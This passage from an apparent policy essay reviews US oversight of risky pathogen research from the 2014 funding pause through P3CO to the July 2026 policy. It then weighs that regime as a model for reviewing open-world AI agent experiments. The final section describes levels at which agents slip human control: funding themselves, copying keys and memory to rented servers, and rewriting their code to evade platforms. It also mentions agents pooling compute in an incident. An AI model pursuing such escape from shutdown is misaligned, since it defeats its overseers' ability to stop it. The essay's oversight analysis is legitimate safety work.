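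The White House announced the funding pause on 17 October 2014. In November the U.S. Government's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2014) gave that year's laboratory incidents as the reason. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reports that the announcement surprised many researchers, but that Lipsitch called it "really excellent news".

### What the pause covered

The U.S. Government (2014) paused new federal funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make certain viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, by the respiratory route. The pause covered influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. Researchers could still test natural viruses unless they expected the tests to strengthen them. Computer modelling and work on isolated genes could also continue.

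NIH initially identified 18 projects that the pause might cover and wrote to the scientists in charge, who worked at 14 institutions. For comparison, Shea notes that the NIH institute most involved had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 fiscal year. The government stopped affected work that it had commissioned under contract, but only asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily.

Seven of the 18 projects later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022). To grant one, the head of the funding agency had to find the research "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. If officials applied that test as written, they judged more than a third of the projects they had first identified too important to delay, which suggests that the original definition was too broad.

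Some critics think the pause was also too narrow. During these years NIH was funding work by the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in which researchers modified a bat coronavirus and found that it could infect human cells. NIH concluded that the project did not meet the criteria for the pause. Defenders of that decision argue that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the modification had not made it more transmissible. The disagreement attracted wide attention only after the COVID-19 pandemic began, when it was too late for any ruling to affect the experiment.

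The pause bound only researchers funded by the American government. The White House asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily, and had no power over foreign laboratories that could pay for their own work. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens is done in the private sector, according to a 2023 estimate quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The same approach would have even less effect on open-world AI experiments, because a hobbyist with $100 and some agents can run one without a federal grant.

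### What the experiments taught

Fouchier and colleagues said the ferret studies had shown that viruses carrying a key H5N1 protein could adapt to mammals, and that some wild strains already had a few of the mutations involved. They expected further experiments to help health officials decide which mutations to watch for and which strains to make vaccines against. In WGBH's *Scientists Put an End to Moratorium on Bird Flu Research* (2013), Kawaoka argued that because the risk already existed in nature, failing to study it put people in danger.

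Their opponents argued that safer work could provide the same protection. The Congressional Research Service lists alternatives that critics have proposed, including universal vaccines, new antiviral drugs, faster vaccine manufacturing and computer modelling. Inglesby told the Board in January 2016 that the benefits of the riskiest experiments were not crucial or unique enough to justify them, and that accounts of those benefits mainly reflected the opinions of supporters of the research.

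The two sides were partly addressing different questions. A universal vaccine would protect people whether or not H5N1 ever adapted to mammals, but developing one would not reveal whether the virus could adapt. The most direct way to find out is to adapt the virus deliberately and see whether it spreads. Fouchier and Kawaoka have the better argument on this narrow point.

It is less clear that the answer has protected anyone. In March 2025 the Congressional Research Service wrote that H5N1 was still not known to spread easily between people, and that it was uncertain whether or when this would change. The experiments showed that H5N1 could adapt to one kind of mammal in a laboratory, which is not enough to predict whether it will spread easily between people. Supporters still argue that the research helps vaccine developers prepare for future mutations, and opponents still say that it does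 not lead to new treatments or vaccines.

### The Gryphon assessment

The government used the pause to commission the independent analysis that Ebright had found missing in 2013. According to the Pandora Report's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens of Pandemic* (2024), NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to study the benefits of the research and the risks from laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks on laboratories, and misuse of published information.

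Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, presented the results to the Board in January 2016. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) compared modified viruses with natural ones, and gain-of-function experiments with other ways of getting the same benefits. For accidents, Gryphon multiplied three estimates: the chance that someone would be infected outside containment, the chance that the resulting outbreak would escape local control, and the harm a global outbreak would do. Where the scientific literature lacked details, such as how often laboratories infect ferrets, Gryphon interviewed the people who did the work.

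Gryphon found that only a small minority of accidents with the most contagious flu viruses would start a local outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks would become pandemics. Making a pandemic flu strain even more transmissible added little risk, because it already spread so well. But making bird flu more transmissible, the kind of change Fouchier and Kawaoka had studied, could increase the risk significantly, because the natural virus did not spread well enough among people to cause a pandemic.

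Gryphon also concluded that theft and sabotage deserved as much attention as accidents. Laboratories monitor their workers' health and can isolate them after an accident. If someone secretly infected a member of the public, that person would not be monitored or isolated, so an outbreak would be much more likely.

The clearest benefits came from fairly routine work. Modifying flu viruses to grow better was essential for producing enough vaccine, and developers of new antiviral drugs needed to test whether viruses could become resistant to them. Gryphon found that experiments like the ferret studies had a smaller benefit. They could help officials judge which animal viruses were most likely to cause a pandemic, particularly when a virus had just emerged, but other kinds of data contributed more. Gryphon's assessment was less favourable than Fouchier and colleagues' claim that transmission studies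 were "essential for pandemic preparedness", but more favourable than Inglesby's view.

#### Objections from both sides

NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2016) record criticism from both supporters and opponents of the research. Inglesby objected to using the 1918 flu, which killed millions of people, as a benchmark for acceptable risk. Steve Eubank of Virginia Tech thought Gryphon might have treated related events as independent, which could make its estimates too high or too low. Fouchier complained that Gryphon's study ignored the extra safety measures in laboratories like the one at Erasmus, and pointed out that nobody had recorded a laboratory infection with the relevant pathogens.

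David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, asked whether Gryphon had interviewed scientists who avoided gain-of-function work. Corey Meyer of Gryphon replied that the firm had invited them but received few strong responses, and that everyone it interviewed used both gain-of-function and alternative methods. This seriously weakens the findings on benefits, because the scientists best placed to judge what the alternatives could achieve were largely missing.

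Casagrande told the Board not to base policy on the absolute risk estimates, which were the weakest part of the study. Nobody could convert a result in ferrets into a prediction for a human city, and the true rate of human error in laboratories was unknown. Gryphon had also expressed risks and benefits in different terms, so the Board could not subtract one from the other.

### The Board's 2016 recommendations

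The Board approved its final report unanimously on 24 May 2016. It concluded that most gain-of-function research needed no additional oversight. It made an exception for work likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly virulent and capable of wide, uncontrollable spread among people. A January draft had also required the pathogen to be resistant to control measures, but Relman argued that resistance was irrelevant once a pathogen had become more transmissible, and the Board dropped it as a separate condition in the final version.

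Such work would need to pass an extra review by experts from several fields before an agency could fund it. The Board listed eight principles for reviewers, which closely resemble the criteria in the later P3CO framework. Among other things, the benefits had to justify the risks, the laboratory had to be able to respond to an accident, and there could be no safer method that worked equally well.

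At the final meeting, members noticed that the rule about safer methods was ambiguous. They decided that an alternative had to address the same scientific question as the proposed experiment. This favours the experimenter, who chooses the question. For example, a universal vaccine may be a very good alternative if the question is how to protect people from a flu pandemic, but it doesn't count as one if the question is whether H5N1 can become transmissible in ferrets.

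The Board also had to choose between banning certain experiments and judging each one on its merits. Relman wanted a presumption against creating any highly transmissible, highly virulent agent that does not exist in nature. Board member Joseph McDade worried that if guidelines listed particular dangers, people would assume that everything else was acceptable. The Board chose general principles, but one came close to Relman's proposal by requiring reviewers to be satisfied that the pathogen could arise naturally.

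Two other recommendations dealt with gaps the pause had exposed. The Board wanted oversight to cover all such research in the United States or by American companies, whoever paid for it. It also asked the government to consider collecting data on laboratory accidents and near misses, which would have made Gryphon's work much easier.

### What the pause achieved and what it cost

The pause gave the government time to replace a broad and confusing category with a narrower one, and to design a review that would take place before funding. Nobody can tell whether it also prevented an accident. Even without the pause, the chance of 18 projects causing a pandemic in three years was small, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that the pause helped.

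The government had expected to finish within a year. But the Board didn't approve its plan for assessing the risks and benefits until May 2015, nearly seven months into the pause (NSABB, 2015). The White House issued guidance for a new review process in January 2017, and the health department lifted the pause that December, when it adopted the P3CO framework. Two projects funded in 2013 went through the new review in 2018 and were approved. Both ended in 2019.

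The pause also affected scientists it did not cover. Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon told the Board in May 2016 that many researchers had stopped work because they feared the pause might apply to them. The government had told researchers in 2014 to ask their funding agency if they were unsure, but Ritterson was still asking for contacts who could tell them their work was not of concern. The Board's chair, Samuel Stanley, thought the uncertainty might have discouraged some young scientists from entering the field.

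Shea had warned at the outset that researchers might leave the field or the work might move to countries with looser rules. It is hard to say how much of this happened. Kanta Subbarao, a flu researcher at NIH, pointed out that Gryphon's assessment, the government's main study of risks and benefits, did not address the consequences of the pause.

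## The P3CO framework and what replaced it

P3CO stands for "Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight". The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) set out the framework's principles in *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017). This guidance did not bind any agency, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, turned it into working rules in its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017).

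### What the framework covered

The rules applied to research that could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. A pathogen counted as a potential pandemic pathogen if it was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and was also likely to be highly virulent, causing significant illness or death. It counted as enhanced if someone had produced it by making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. The test applied to the end product, so a researcher who started with a bird virus that rarely infects people could still need a review if the altered virus would meet both conditions.

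Natural pathogens did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were. HHS also excluded surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing samples, and vaccine work, including making faster-growing strains. The vaccine exclusion protected the routine work that Gryphon had found most useful.

HHS did not attach numbers to "likely" or "highly", so officials had to judge case by case what a reasonable person would expect from an experiment nobody had done. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked HHS in 2023 to develop standard terms for identifying covered proposals. HHS had not done so by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

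### How a proposal moved through the review

Suppose a virologist wanted a grant to find out which mutations let bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The virologist's university had to approve the work first, usually through a biosafety committee. Peer reviewers for NIH then judged whether the research was sound and noted any hazards.

If they recommended the proposal for funding, it went to the staff of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most research of this kind. A NIAID committee decided whether the experiment needed further review, based on how likely it was to produce an enhanced pathogen. According to GAO, if the experiment did need further review, the virologist could accept that review, change or remove the experiment, or submit a new proposal.

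A virologist who accepted the review had to submit an analysis of the risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks. HHS then assembled a group with expertise in areas such as biosafety, law, ethics and public health, plus someone to give the funding agency's perspective. The group could recommend funding the work, not funding it, or funding it on conditions, such as checking that existing antiviral drugs still worked against the altered virus.

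The group only made a recommendation. NIAID took the final decision, wrote any conditions into the grant, and reported the decision to HHS and the White House.

### The eight criteria

The group had to recommend against funding if a proposal failed any one of these criteria:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
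3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible and less risky method would answer the same question equally well.
5. The researcher and institution have shown that they can do the work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
6. The researchers will communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows the government and the institution to manage the risks throughout the project.
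8. The research is ethically justifiable, taking into account values such as avoiding harm, justice and scientific freedom.

The third criterion is central to the review, but HHS gave the group no method for weighing a slightly better guess about which wild viruses to watch against a very small chance of a pandemic, so the group had to rely on judgement.

The fourth criterion lets the researcher choose the question, as the Board's version did, and requires an alternative to work "equally" well. A method that gave most of the answer at a thousandth of the risk would not count, but a reviewer could still use it to argue that the riskier method's extra benefit was too small to meet the third criterion.

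The fifth criterion is the easiest to check, because reviewers can look at a laboratory's equipment, training and past accidents. But a laboratory can do little once an infected worker has gone home and passed on the virus. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) therefore recommended that state or local health authorities also approve these experiments. A maximum-containment laboratory in Boston had already needed approval from the city's health authorities.

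### The four reviews

HHS reviewed only four projects under the framework. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that coordinated the reviews, lists them in ASPR's *Research Reviews*:

| Project | Referred | The group's finding | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmissibility of avian influenza viruses in mammals | 2018 | Acceptable, with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019; support ended in August 2020 |
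| Airborne transmission of H7N9 flu viruses | 2018 | Acceptable, with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019; support has since ended |
| Centers of Excellence for Influenza Research and Surveillance | 2019 | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded only the other parts, until March 2021 |
| Unnamed project | 2024 | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | NIAID funded none of it |

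NIH had moved the two approved projects' money to other work during the pause. So the only enhanced-pathogen experiments HHS ever approved under the framework belonged to projects NIH had chosen to fund before the pause. In both cases, the group concluded that no safer method would answer the question equally well.

The group turned down the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two projects, and NIAID followed its recommendation every time. That is some evidence that the review was more than a formality, though four cases are too few to say how strict it was.

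### What critics disliked

#### Few referrals

Four referrals seems few for an agency of NIH's size. NIH officials told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 the agency supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins on the government's dual-use list. Dual-use research is work whose results someone could misuse to cause harm.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the framework than it seems, because a project could use a listed pathogen without making it more dangerous, for instance by testing a drug against it. A researcher could also drop a risky experiment as soon as NIAID raised the possibility of a review, and ASPR's list would not show that effect of the framework. Outsiders can't tell how often this happened, because HHS does not publish how many proposals its agencies changed or rejected over the risk.

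#### Secrecy

Inglesby and Lipsitch complained that HHS had approved the first two projects without telling the public. News of the approvals came out in January 2019. HHS did not name the reviewers or release their analysis of the risks and benefits, although NIH publishes the membership of its ordinary review committees.

Agencies have decent reasons for some secrecy. A proposal contains ideas a rival could copy and sometimes details that would help an attacker. CDC officials told GAO that agencies should consider security risks and proprietary information when deciding what to publish. ASPR likewise withholds information about the 2024 project because NIAID did not fund it.

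Inglesby and Lipsitch accepted that HHS could leave out some details, but they wanted it to publish its assessment, including any dissenting views, before it released any money. They pointed out that a bad decision in an ordinary NIH grant review, which is kept private, mostly wastes money that could have paid for other science, while a bad decision about a potential pandemic pathogen could kill people who had no part in the research.

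They have the better argument, at least about the general findings. HHS agencies already report risks and safety measures for dual-use projects to other parts of the government, and some officials told GAO that they would support publishing more. ASPR eventually posted short accounts of the four cases, but these don't explain why the two approved projects were acceptable and the other two weren't, so a scientist planning a similar experiment would learn little from them.

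#### Conflicts of interest

NIAID had a stake in the research it was helping to oversee. OSTP had encouraged agencies to put the review in an office that did not report to the head of the unit proposing to fund the work. HHS followed this advice for the review group, which worked at the department level, but NIAID still chose which proposals the group saw.

Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted most of the reviewers to come from universities and non-profits, because even an official from another part of HHS works for the department funding the research. A funding agency still needs some role because its staff know the science and may be the only people who have read a long proposal closely enough to spot a single dangerous experiment. But nobody had to check the proposals NIAID decided not to refer, and outside reviewers in the department's group would not have fixed that weakness.

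#### Private money

The framework covered only research that HHS was considering funding, so a company or foundation could pay for the same ferret study without a P3CO review. OSTP had planned to evaluate the new rules within a year of adoption, then start considering how to cover research regardless of who paid for it. In 2026 the government was still planning to explore how to do that.

Inglesby and Lipsitch saw a partial solution in NIH's older guidelines on recombinant DNA, which is genetic material combined in a laboratory. An institution that receives federal money for recombinant DNA research must follow the guidelines in all such research, including experiments funded by others. This approach would cover privately funded experiments at a university that also receives federal money, but not those at a company that never applies for a federal grant.

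### The 2023 recommendations and the 2024 policy

The COVID-19 pandemic exposed a problem with the framework's definition. The virus kills a small share of the people it infects, but it spread so easily that it killed millions. A pathogen like it might not have counted as "highly virulent", so an experiment that produced one might have escaped review.

In February 2022 the government asked the Board to evaluate P3CO and the separate rules for dual-use research (NSABB, *Rapport original du National Science Advisory Board for Biodefence des Etats Unis*, 2023, a French website's copy of the Board's report). Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that the Board's draft would extend reviews beyond pathogens with high fatality rates. The Board had discussed software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. Its final recommendations, in early 2023, would also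 have ended the automatic exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work.

Lipsitch thought the draft made important advances but left a lot out. Other scientists worried that the Board's approach would bring too much ordinary research under review.

In May 2024, OSTP published a policy that combined the dual-use rules with the review of enhanced pathogens. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that more studies would need special review than before, but fewer than under the previous year's proposal. OSTP also replaced the old term with "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" and paid more attention to threats to crops and animals. Research on extinct pathogens would receive the closest scrutiny.

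Lipsitch gave this policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer and more specific in many ways, but he was disappointed that the government would still not give the public detailed information about the risky research. The new rules therefore addressed the complaint about vague definitions better than the one about secrecy.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy that succeeded P3CO was due to take effect, President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace it, so its rules were never properly tested.

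### Executive Order 14292

On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on "dangerous gain-of-function research". It required agencies to stop funding such research in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend funding for it elsewhere until a new policy was in place. NIH applied the order even to collaborations it did not fund, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine.

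NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025. About half involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news story. Tuberculosis spreads fairly slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Other suspended projects studied the antibodies people produce against deadly viruses and did not work directly with the viruses.

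In July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations to protest against the suspension of dozens of grants, arguing that it would delay treatments and diagnostic tests. By then, NIH had stopped ten times as many projects in a few months as HHS had reviewed under P3CO in more than six years. The tuberculosis and antibody cases suggest that much of the difference came from a looser definition rather than from dangerous work that P3CO had missed.

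### The July 2026 policy

The replacement took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. It replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier dual-use and P3CO guidance.

It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
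- disrupting a useful immune response to it, or making a vaccine against it less effective;
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

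The first outcome includes mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Some scientists fear they could threaten living things in general.

HHS had used almost the same list of outcomes in 2017. Under P3CO, reviewers used it to identify which experiments with potential pandemic pathogens needed extra care. The list now helps determine whether the government can fund an experiment with any microbe, toxin or infectious material that harms people, animals, plants, food or equipment, including those that could not cause a pandemic.

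The ban has a second condition that keeps it from covering much of microbiology. The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The examples given are a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity.

#### Banned research and potentially dangerous research

Research falls under the ban if it could have those serious consequences and it seeks one of the seven outcomes, achieves one, or has a substantial risk of doing so. "Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research could have the same results but is less likely to. Research fits this second category only if experts think an outcome has a "non-trivial" chance of occurring, not just a remote theoretical one. The government can fund it after an independent review.

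The virologist's ferret study would almost certainly fall under the ban, because it aims to make a bird virus more transmissible among mammals. The two flu projects that HHS approved in 2018 would too, if they had the same aim. A better safety plan or a more convincing account of the benefits would probably not change that.

Other cases are much harder to judge. A company developing an antiviral drug may grow a virus in the presence of the drug to see whether resistance appears. This test, which Gryphon considered necessary, could produce the third outcome on the list. The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, and according to a footnote, readers should weigh a study's contribution to such products against its possible harm. But the company would have to work out for itself whether these provisions make the test acceptable. The definition no longer includes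 P3CO's clear exclusions for surveillance and vaccine production.

The aim of the independent review has also changed. Under the 2017 framework, the P3CO group asked whether a dangerous experiment was valuable enough to justify the risk. The new reviewers must mainly make sure a proposed experiment does not fall under the ban, and the researcher's safety plan must explain how the team will avoid creating anything that does.

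#### Who reviews the research

Researchers must first declare in writing whether a proposal involves dangerous or potentially dangerous work, and an official at their institution must certify the application. If the research might be covered, the researcher carries out an initial risk-benefit analysis with an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five life-science experts who have no conflict of interest. The government encourages institutions to include local residents on the committee but does not require it.

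If an agency is considering funding the proposal, the researcher and the committee prepare a full assessment and a safety plan. These go to one independent third-party body that reviews proposals for the whole federal government. It should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable. In a declared health or agricultural emergency, or when the research is critical to national security, senior officials can ask for a recommendation within 30 days.

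The new body addresses several complaints about P3CO. It must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report each year on its recommendations. ASPR plans to have it run by a federally funded research and development centre, a type of organisation that works for the government but operates separately from it. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be grading their own homework, according to the translated *Science* story.

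That is only partly true. The funding agencies set up the body, check the researchers' declarations first, and make the final decision after hearing its recommendation. A bill introduced in the Senate in March 2025 would have gone further by giving an independent board the power to approve or refuse funding. It had passed a committee by 11 votes to 2 and was awaiting a full Senate vote when the Washington Examiner published *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*.

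#### Checks and penalties

The body can also examine proposals that nobody has flagged. Each year it may audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of negative declarations, in which researchers state that their work is not covered. If it audited the full 25 percent, a laboratory that filed ten false declarations would have about a 94 percent chance of having at least one audited. This addresses the weakness in P3CO, under which a proposal went ahead if NIAID did not refer it.

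But 25 percent is a maximum, and there is no minimum, so the body could do no audits and still comply. The number of audits will depend on its budget and staff, which the government has not announced.

After receiving funding, researchers must keep checking whether their work meets the definition of dangerous research. If it does, they must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years. The same penalties can apply to someone who failed to recognise an unexpected danger.

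#### Private and computational research

The ban applies to federal money, but the reporting rules also cover privately funded research. A university that receives federal life-science funding must evaluate all its life-science research and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous work to its main federal funder once a year. It does not have to stop a privately funded project, though the government strongly encourages it to have plans for doing so. Inglesby and Lipsitch recommended a similar approach in 2020.

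An institution without federal funding has no such duty. The government encourages it to follow similar procedures and warns that not doing so may affect its chances of getting federal money later. A private company with no interest in grants can ignore that warning. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States, and has left a working group to explore the options.

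Purely computational research is also outside the ban, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Scientists may develop software or use it to design a new pathogen, but the rules on dangerous research apply once a proposal includes plans to make the pathogen. OSTP will set up a group of officials to monitor developments involving both biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) highlights this monitoring, but monitoring gives the group no power to stop a project.

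### Objections to the new rules

Few of the critics object to oversight itself. ASM (2026) supports a robust review process but considers the definitions too broad and the distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. That distinction now determines whether a project is eligible for review or banned outright, so the ambiguity is more harmful than it was under P3CO.

The policy's text supports the complaint. It allows potentially dangerous research after review and requires a safety plan for it, but defines that plan as "not a plan on how to allow for" such research. An institution could reasonably read this definition as an instruction to remove the risky part of the research, or as a drafting error.

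Even Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, was unsure what to make of the policy. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes him as saying that the possible ways of implementing it range "from too permissive to too restrictive". ASPR describes the policy as a single, clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. One policy is simpler than several, but Lipsitch thinks officials could apply this one in almost opposite ways.

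Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon she thought the government intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. She also pointed out that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict the outcome. That unpredictability is a serious problem for rules that punish people for failing to anticipate or recognise a danger. Under such rules, a cautious scientist may avoid an entire subject even when a reviewer would have approved the work.

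Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the United States should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. Better facilities would make accidents less likely, but they would not stop people elsewhere from following published instructions in worse laboratories.

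Another critic, quoted by Infection Control Today (2026), asked what specific gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members. The second question is still open, but the first has a reasonable answer. Under P3CO, nobody outside the funding agency routinely checked proposals that the agency had not referred, and the public did not know who the reviewers were.

### Where implementation stands

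Agencies had 90 days to establish the independent body and 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions. Counting from the policy's release, the deadlines were 26 October and 25 November 2026. In early December ASPR had not announced any members and was still promising further details about the body "at a later date" on its page. NIH and the other agencies do not appear to have issued their guidance either. The policy's introduction gives department heads 180 days for implementation guidance, so some of them may believe they have until January.

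The delay matters because NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lets flagged projects move forward only once agencies have published their guidance and the review body exists. Until then, the tuberculosis and antibody studies that NIH stopped in 2025 remain paused along with any work that is actually dangerous, and their researchers have no independent reviewer to hear their case. The 30-day emergency route depends on the same body.

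Universities and other institutions have until January 2027 to set up their committees, appoint a contact official and start training researchers. They will have little time left once the agencies explain how the definitions apply. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that institutions and researchers are responsible for identifying potentially dangerous work, so many of them may have to begin classifying experiments before their auditors have been chosen.

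## How far the comparison with pathogen research holds

The American pathogen rules would be a natural model for reviewing open-world experiments if the two kinds of research were dangerous in the same way. The argument from analogy has four premises:

1. Reviewers can define the dangerous experiments and tell them apart from ordinary research.
2. The experiments create a danger that was not there before.
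3. The danger can spread by itself, and nobody can recall it.
4. Containment is the main safeguard for outsiders, and it sometimes fails.

All four are roughly true of the ferret studies. If they are also true of open-world experiments on groups of AI agents, the reasons for reviewing the pathogen work in advance apply to agents too. If some are false, prior review may still be a good idea, but its supporters will need another argument.

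### Defining the dangerous experiments

"Gain of function" is a poor label for dangerous research. Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, found 20,099 biomedical papers that use the phrase in the title or abstract. About 73 percent concern mutations, mostly in human genes, and involve no microbe. Software and human readers narrowed the rest to 145 papers that seemed to be about dangerous research, 59 of which were reviews or commentary. Only 15 of the experiments met any of the seven criteria in the 2025 executive order, about one for every 1,340 papers that use the phrase. Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023), in *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, also describe the worrying work as a very small fraction of biological research.

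The true number could be lower than 15, because the executive order also requires a risk of serious consequences for society, a condition the count leaves out. It could also be higher, because the team excluded 47 experiments on drug resistance. Most of these studied resistance that had arisen naturally, but in one, researchers engineered resistance into *Candida albicans*, a fungus that infects people, and tested it in mice. That experiment looks a lot like one of the seven outcomes.

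Searching for the phrase also misses most of the research that matters. None of the 15 papers is about flu, so they don't include the ferret studies that started the dispute. Godbold and colleagues separately collected 62 papers in which researchers moved genes between microbes and gave the recipient a new ability linked to disease. Most of these met the criteria, but only 12 used the phrase in the title or abstract.

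Reading the experiments works better than searching for a label, but experts still disagree. Three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience, judged 22 virus studies. They agreed that nine were dangerous and six were not, and split on seven. (The published table lists one study as both unanimous and split, so the totals may be slightly off.) In one of the split cases, researchers had replaced a gene in vaccinia virus with its monkeypox counterpart, and the new virus did not suppress the immune system. The most experienced specialist pointed out that the researchers seemed to have expected it to. Officials reviewing a proposal have only the expected result to go on, so they will probably disagree more often than these specialists, who had the finished papers.

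The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* tries to define the AI equivalent as giving a system abilities that no sane person would want it to have. That definition doesn't help much with agents, because many sane people want agents that can email strangers or find flaws in software. One reply points out that all technological development adds functions to matter, so what counts is how dangerous the new function is. Another suggests that AI researchers should name the particular functions that worry them, as biologists do.

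*COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* lists four abilities of pathogens: infecting new hosts, spreading, causing disease and escaping medical countermeasures. The rough equivalents for agents would be reaching new kinds of accounts and systems, copying themselves or passing instructions to other agents, doing more harm per contact, and avoiding detection or shutdown.

Parts of this list are easier to check than the P3CO criteria. A reviewer can tell whether an agent is able to email strangers by inspecting its accounts and tools before the experiment, whereas P3CO reviewers had to guess whether a virus nobody had made yet would spread widely and cause severe disease. But a definition based on access alone would cover every company whose agents write to customers, which is a much larger class than 15 papers in 20,000.

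A definition based on how the agents will behave would be narrower but hard to apply to a group. As Bariach and Law argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), well-behaved agents do not necessarily form a well-behaved group. A workable rule would probably combine access with a threshold, such as the number of agents or the number of strangers they may contact, but there is little evidence yet about where to set that threshold.

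### What an experiment adds

Fouchier and Kawaoka made viruses that, as far as anyone knew, existed nowhere else. If their funders had turned them down, those viruses would probably not have existed, at least for a while. The agents in the AI Village run on models that anyone can pay to use. If Sage had never started the project, Rob Pike would not have received the email its agents sent him, but anyone else with a subscription could have had an agent send it.

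The same is true of large groups. For *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University gave swarms of off-the-shelf coding agents a topic or a field, supplied no scientific ideas, and told them to make progress and not stop. Within weeks, the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs that the two researchers think would take them months to review. Some of the results came from a model that had been publicly available for almost two months. The researchers conclude that no single company or institution can control how fast this kind of work spreads.

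So most open-world experiments add exposure, meaning more messages to more strangers. The harm from misleading emails is roughly proportional to the number sent, so a reviewer who cuts the limit from 300 to 30 prevents most of it. Viruses are different because a single infection outside the laboratory may be enough to start an outbreak.

Some experiments do create something new. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models with the providers' safety filters switched off, and according to AISI's *Incident Report*, nobody can buy the models in those configurations. Model providers also test models they have not released. The combination of agents can also be new. After an incident in its own tests, OpenAI concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents that pooled their work and computing power had become much more capable than any one of them alone.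 Similarly, some wild flu strains already had a few of the mutations in the ferret studies, and the danger came from putting the full set together.

An AI experiment may not stay novel for long, though, whereas wild bird flu might never acquire the ability that Fouchier and Kawaoka gave it. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to have similar capabilities to its own soon. A reviewer would therefore have to compare each experiment with the agents available at the time, and one that deserved refusal in spring might be unremarkable by autumn.

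### Whether the danger can spread and whether anyone can recall it

Once a flu virus has infected someone outside the laboratory, it can spread without further help from the people who made it. Each infected person supplies the material for more copies, and the outbreak grows as long as each case leads to more than one other on average.

An agent needs someone to pay for it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, point out that today's agents depend on computing power and accounts supplied by a human, who can end an agent by stopping the program or cancelling its login details. They describe four levels at which this dependence weakens:

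- **Level 1:** A person supplies the accounts, computing power and money.
- **Level 2:** The agent controls its own funds and expects to earn at least as much as it spends on the model, tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. A hosting company can still end it by closing its server.
- **Level 3:** The agent rents new servers and copies its keys, instructions and memory to them, so closing one server no longer ends it.
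- **Level 4:** The agent also changes its own code and tactics when platforms try to stop it.

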